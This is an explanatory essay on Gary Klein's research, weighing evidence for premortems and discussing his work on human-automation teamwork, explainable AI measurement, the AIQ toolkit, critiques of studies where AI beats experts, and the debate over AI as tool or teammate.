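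A failed replication of a related method is another reason for caution. In 2004, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an upcoming exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). Their study does not count directly against the premortem, because the students considered what might go wrong rather than assuming the worst had already happened. Klein would expect the students' method to work less well.

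Across these experiments, the best-supported effect of a premortem is that it lowers people's confidence in their plan. People are often too optimistic about new projects, so lower confidence will often be more accurate, but a premortem could also make a team doubt a sound plan. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to compare people's confidence with how their plans turned out.

### Does it make dissent safe?

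Klein's second claim is that a premortem makes people more willing to speak up. He thinks projects fail partly because team members who see problems keep quiet during planning. In a premortem, their task is to point out weaknesses, and he says that people who find one that others have missed feel valued for their intelligence and experience. In one session at a Fortune 50-size company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Few executives would be likely to raise that possibility in an ordinary planning meeting.

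McDermott's recollection supports the idea that the exercise changes what people feel they should do. The new graduate felt pressure to prove they belonged in the room by saying something insightful. In most meetings, that pressure might lead a junior employee to agree with the plan, but in the premortem it encouraged the graduate to find fault with it. The consulting firm McKinsey goes further, telling managers that the "very structure of a premortem makes it safe to identify problems."

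The experiments hardly test this, because students who review a plan they didn't write, for a researcher they may never meet again, risk nothing by criticising it. Keysor and colleagues expected group premortems to lower confidence more than individual ones, but found no significant difference among 43 students, a sample too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, their results and Gandhi's suggest that the drop in confidence doesn't depend on making a group feel safe, since people who do the exercise alone also become less confident.

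Gallop and his co-authors came closer to testing the claim. During the torpedo exercise, observers recorded how often people offered a different perspective or criticised an idea, and the researchers concluded that the premortem helped teams air differing views. But they had formed these teams for the experiment, so members had less reason to fear speaking up than they would in front of their own boss.

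Experience in government suggests that the structure of a premortem is not enough to make honesty safe. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommend premortems for national security strategy but warn that news of one could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. Participants could also use the exercise to water down a plan. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore run premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, so some of the safety had to exist before the exercise began. In Klein's version, people write their reasons alone but then read them aloud in front of the project manager, so an employee who expects to be punished for honesty can leave the dangerous reason off the list.

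### Do projects turn out better?

Kahneman called the premortem "low-cost, high-payoff." In a remark quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), he guessed that doing one on a plan about to be adopted would not usually cause people to abandon the plan, but that they would probably adjust it in ways everyone recognised as beneficial.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams (68 people) early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team identified 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Few teams scaled back their designs, though, so listing a problem evidently doesn't make people willing to give up something they want to build.

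The longest record of use comes from the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina. EFCOG, an association of contractors that work at such sites, reviewed 39 premortems done on real projects there over almost eight years. It reported that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. But the review came from practitioners who were recommending the method, and finding more risks doesn't guarantee that a project will finish on time or avoid an accident.

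In one of the few studies to measure performance, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises, checking their plans with either a premortem or the standard military method. Teams that used the premortem committed fewer fouls and were less likely to become fixated, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is encouraging, but a short exercise with a clear count of errors is very different from a project that takes years and may fail for reasons outside the team's control. A stronger test would randomly assign real projects to a premortem or an ordinary review of the same length, then compare their delays, costs and failures.

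## How did Klein come to work on automation and explainable AI, and what does he argue?

A critique of artificial intelligence led Klein to study experts in the 1970s, but he came to work on automation through research on teams. In the early 2000s, he and several colleagues worked out what people must do to coordinate with each other, and then asked how much of it a machine could do.

### Joint activity

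*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) begins with an exchange between two anaesthetists during an operation on a brain aneurysm. The senior anaesthetist came back into the room, looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior replied that this was better than a slow heartbeat. An outsider would learn very little from this reply, but the senior doctor understood from it that the heart had first slowed down and that the treatment had then made it beat too fast.

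They could be this brief because they had common ground, which means the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that parties to a joint activity share. These parties intend to work together, and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are therefore not engaged in a joint activity, but two musicians playing a duet are. Klein had earlier defined coordination as carrying out a shared script to reach a common goal. He and his co-authors now thought this too narrow, because drivers on a motorway coordinate with hardly any script and no common goal beyond getting home safely.

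Joint activity also depends on what they call the basic compact, an often tacit agreement to coordinate and to keep the coordination from breaking down. In their example, Bob plans to follow Alice's car home from a party because she knows the way and he doesn't. If she has agreed to this, she will slow down, avoid complicated short cuts and tell him before she goes her own way. If a friend merely mentions to Alice that Bob will be behind her, neither she nor Bob can be sure what the other has agreed to. Bob may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and give up, while she circles back to look for him.

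People who enter the compact therefore agree to put some of their own goals aside, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before they drop out. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another's actions.

### Ten challenges for automation

Later in 2004, Klein and his co-authors joined with the psychologist Robert Hoffman to turn this analysis into ten challenges for designers who wanted automation to act as a "team player". Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, restate them as rules for an intelligent agent, a program or robot that acts with some independence. The ten fall into four groups:

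- Commitment: the agent must enter into the basic compact and help to maintain common ground.
- Mutual understanding: it must model its teammates' intentions, behave predictably, signal its own status and intentions, and interpret the signals of others.
- Changing course: it must accept direction, negotiate goals, and plan and solve problems jointly with the team.
- Attention and effort: it must help direct the team's attention and keep down the time and energy that coordination costs.

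An aircraft with ice on one wing illustrates the problem of attention. The automation can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The pilots may discover the problem only when the automation reaches its limit and they have to take over, late and unprepared. Klein and his co-authors doubted that an alarm at a fixed threshold would solve this, because they thought such alarms usually go off too late, or so early that they become a nuisance.

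Predictability is difficult for a different reason. Making an agent more flexible can make it harder to work with, even though a program that adapts to its operator's habits sounds like a better partner. The operator can no longer be sure what the program will do next, and may become less willing to adapt in return.

The group concluded that no automation that existed or was foreseeable in 2004 could fully enter into a basic compact. They thought agents might eventually join teams the way a young child or a novice can, tending to take instructions too literally and miss what matters.

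### Domesticating AI

Klein returned to the subject when the website Edge asked its contributors to write about machines that think. In *Domination Versus Domestication*, Klein (2015) offers an alternative to the fear that people and superintelligent machines will fight for control. He suggests that people might domesticate AI much as they turned wolves into faithful dogs, making it a collaborator with the give and take of a favourite colleague. He expects this to be much harder than building faster machines.

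To show why, he imagines a driver whose GPS gives a direction that seems wrong. If a friend were reading the map, the driver would ask "Are you sure?", or just "Left?" in a doubtful voice. The GPS can't respond to either. It can estimate how long each route will take, but it can't consider whether its assumptions are plausible or work out what explanation would satisfy this driver. Klein concludes that it is a powerful tool but a poor partner in joint activity.

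He also thinks research on trust in automation is too narrow, because it deals mainly with whether operators can believe a system's outputs and whether someone has hacked it. People also trust colleagues who want them to succeed, whose thinking they understand, who admit mistakes and accept blame, and who share their values. They discover whether a colleague shares their values by seeing how the colleague chooses when two values conflict.

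At the end of the essay, Klein suggests that people who spend years communicating through devices may lose social skills and start to treat others as tools. He writes that if AI systems became trustworthy while people forgot how to be, domination by AI might be a good outcome after all. He offers no evidence that this is happening, and the passage is best read as a provocation.

The dog comparison is also hard to reconcile with the GPS example, because a dog can't explain itself either. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum, mentions researchers who cite search-and-rescue dogs as proof that a teammate need not think like a human. A handler learns from long experience when to rely on the dog. Explanation may therefore be only one way to build trust, although it matters more when a system advises on unfamiliar problems and the user has no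 such experience.

The GPS example is also dated. Anyone can now ask a language model "Are you sure?" and get a fluent reply, often with reasons. This addresses Klein's complaint only if the reply helps the user tell good advice from bad. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, finds that fluency often increases trust without improving decisions.

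Telling people how confident an AI is may not help much either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses a study in which radiologists who received AI predictions performed no better on average. They often overruled the AI when it was confident, and gave up their own better judgements when it was uncertain. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes research by Alex Moehring, who had disappointing results with fact-checkers as well. The radiologists could not question their tool as they might a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether a conversation would have helped them.

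### Making sense of an AI system

By 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding a programme on explainable AI, research on making AI systems' outputs and behaviour understandable to their users. Klein joined the programme's psychology team through his firm MacroCognition. He co-wrote the team's main paper on measurement, with Hoffman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition as lead author, and its literature review, with Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University as lead author.

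Klein already had a theory of how people work out what is going on, the data/frame model of sensemaking, which he and colleagues published in 2007. A frame is a person's working account of a situation, and data are the observations and inferences that bear on it. The frame guides what the person looks for, and what they find may lead them to revise it. The lieutenant in the burning house, for example, began with the frame of an ordinary kitchen fire, but the heat and quiet didn't fit it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, adds that good decision makers look for evidence both for and against their frame, and that poor decisions often come from fixating on one explanation.

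Someone who gets a strange output from an AI system has to make sense of it in the same way. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats an explanation as an interaction rather than a property of a statement. What counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. One user may want to know how a system works in general, while another may want to know why it has just made a particular decision or how to avoid its failures.

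They hypothesize that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and fails. A better mental model would then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommend measuring each step separately, along with the user's curiosity.

Their satisfaction questionnaire shows that this work was at an early stage. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether its items were relevant, and the items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). Eight volunteers then used it to rate explanations of everyday technologies, such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08). Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid. That conclusion is generous because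 they had written the bad explanations themselves and put errors and irrelevant details into them.

Satisfaction with an explanation can also be misleading. In the later paper *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, including Klein (2021), warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that more explanation may simply make them trust a system more. They also complain that developers often build software around a belief about what makes a good explanation and never check whether it helps anyone.

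The 2019 review recommends testing the person and the AI together, because the AI's accuracy alone doesn't show how well the two will perform. It also recommends explanations that users can explore, for instance by trying to predict what the system will do or looking for its errors. In a related study, Mueller and others tested people's mental models by asking them why an AI system might fail. This is close to a premortem, in which people explain why a plan might fail.

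Later experiments have cast doubt on the first steps in the chain. Miller reports that explanations often had little effect on decisions, although some studies did find a benefit. Many people don't engage with the explanations at all, and in some experiments the explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced this overreliance slightly, but it did not significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked it least of the methods tested.

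Miller's remedy draws directly on the data/frame model. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system has to make sense of both the patient's symptoms and the system's output, and most explainable AI helps only with the output. Miller would have the system hold back its recommendation and give evidence for and against whatever diagnoses the doctor is considering. This fits how Klein thinks experts work, but Miller's paper does not test the approach.

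### The AIQ toolkit

In 2021 Klein's company announced that he was leading work on a set of practical tools for developers, trainers and users. ShadowBox's *AIQ* (the letters stand for "Artificial Intelligence Quotient") lists a tutorial, a scorecard and the measurement scales. The company's current page, ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*, adds a mental model matrix, which prompts a team to write down what it believes about a system and its users:

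| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| System | What it does, and by what method | Where it goes wrong, and why |
| User | What people must do to get good results | What tends to confuse people |

Most manuals mainly cover the left-hand column. The right-hand column reflects Klein's earlier interviews, in which he also asked how a less experienced person might go wrong.

The cognitive tutorial is meant to fall between a manual and a training course. It identifies where users misunderstand a system, then teaches them its limits, its common errors and the workarounds experienced users have learned. ShadowBox's example is machine translation, where many people can operate the software but have little idea why it makes mistakes. The company says the tutorial has been used with translation software, but it gives no figures on whether users then caught more errors.

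The scorecard is for developers. Systems at the lowest level offer no explanations, while those in the middle show some of their reasoning, for example through a decision tree. At the highest level, a system identifies the reasons for its failures and lets users make changes and learn from the effects. ShadowBox says it knows of no real example of the highest level. Users of today's language models can do part of this by rewording a question and comparing the answers, but they have to work out for themselves why an answer changed.

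### Claims that AI beats experts

Klein has also written advice for readers of studies in which AI outperforms professionals. Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, reproduces his four tests, which he applied to a study of heart problems in hospital emergency departments:

1. Did both sides have a chance to learn? The algorithm learned from patients' outcomes. Emergency doctors often never hear what happened to a patient after the shift, so they lack the feedback that skilled intuition needs.
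2. Are the experts' "biases" really errors? The doctors relied on the information they had, along with their training and checklists. Nobody showed them the 16,405 variables that the algorithm used.
3. Does the AI contain smuggled expertise? The algorithm drew on health records, and Klein suspects that many of the entries reflected the judgement of experienced staff.
4. Does the task need so much data? The algorithm predicted best with 224 variables, but its performance levelled off at about 20. Klein thinks doctors could learn to use that many.

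The study is very probably one by the economist Mullainathan and the physician Obermeyer on how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They conclude that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

Their work also supplies the best reply to Klein. The doctors lacked most of the algorithm's variables, but they had information that it lacked, including the physical examination, so they might have had good reasons for not testing some patients whom it rated as high-risk. MPOG's *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a set of Obermeyer's slides, describes how the researchers checked this by following untested patients. The rate of serious heart problems and deaths among them exceeded the 2% that the slides give as a clinical threshold, which suggests that the doctors had missed real cases.

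Klein's tests help explain why the algorithm outperformed the doctors, but they don't disprove that it did. A lack of feedback may explain why a doctor misses a heart attack, but the patient still goes undiagnosed. Klein's fourth test is the most constructive because it suggests a way to improve doctors' diagnoses. Even then, knowing the right twenty variables may not be enough. Klein had agreed with Kahneman that formulas often outperform people because they apply weak cues more consistently.

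The tests can be applied to newer claims. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a comparison of instructions on 12 real emergency calls. According to Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*, the developers built the system on dispatchers' own training materials, so it contains human expertise. That affects who deserves the credit, but a bystander would still want the better instructions. A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers used past calls, so they could not see whether more patients would have survived.

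Klein's list also leaves out the useful question of whether the contest measures the expert's actual job. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, an emergency doctor objects to scoring doctors on how well they guess the final diagnosis. Their first task is to rule out whatever could kill the patient, so they put a heart attack ahead of heartburn even when heartburn is more likely.

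### Tool or teammate?

In his 2015 essay, Klein predicts that AI will become "more than a tool, more than our servant." ShadowBox takes nearly the opposite position on its current page, writing that AI is built to serve and that AI systems "are not our teammates, they are tools."

Both statements call existing AI a tool, but they differ about what to aim for. Klein hoped that AI would become a collaborator, while ShadowBox wants developers to design systems around users' needs and to preserve human expertise. In 2021 the company itself spoke of helping people and AI "better collaborate", so its language has probably become firmer. But the later page is unsigned and undated, and a company's design principles are weak evidence that Klein has given up his long-term hope.

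The disagreement is much older than ShadowBox. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) contrasts the idea of the computer as a colleague with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 vision of tools that extend a person's abilities and stay under the person's control. Researchers close to Klein's field still argue about it, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

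Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, favors treating AI as a teammate. Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, reports her view that people and AI can make better decisions together. But researchers use the word "teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams, nearly half of which studied an assistant that acted only when the user told it to. Such an assistant has no part in setting goals or changing the plan, so its work with the user is hardly joint activity by the standards that Klein and his colleagues set in 2004. *What's in a Name?* (2026) likewise finds that the term is used more widely than the evidence about its effects justifies.

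In Fortune (2025), Nelson Lim of the research organisation RAND tells managers to treat AI as a teammate and to introduce it as they would a new employee. He wants staff to learn its limits and likely failures, and to start it on less critical tasks. Apart from the word "teammate", this is close to what ShadowBox's tutorial is designed to teach.
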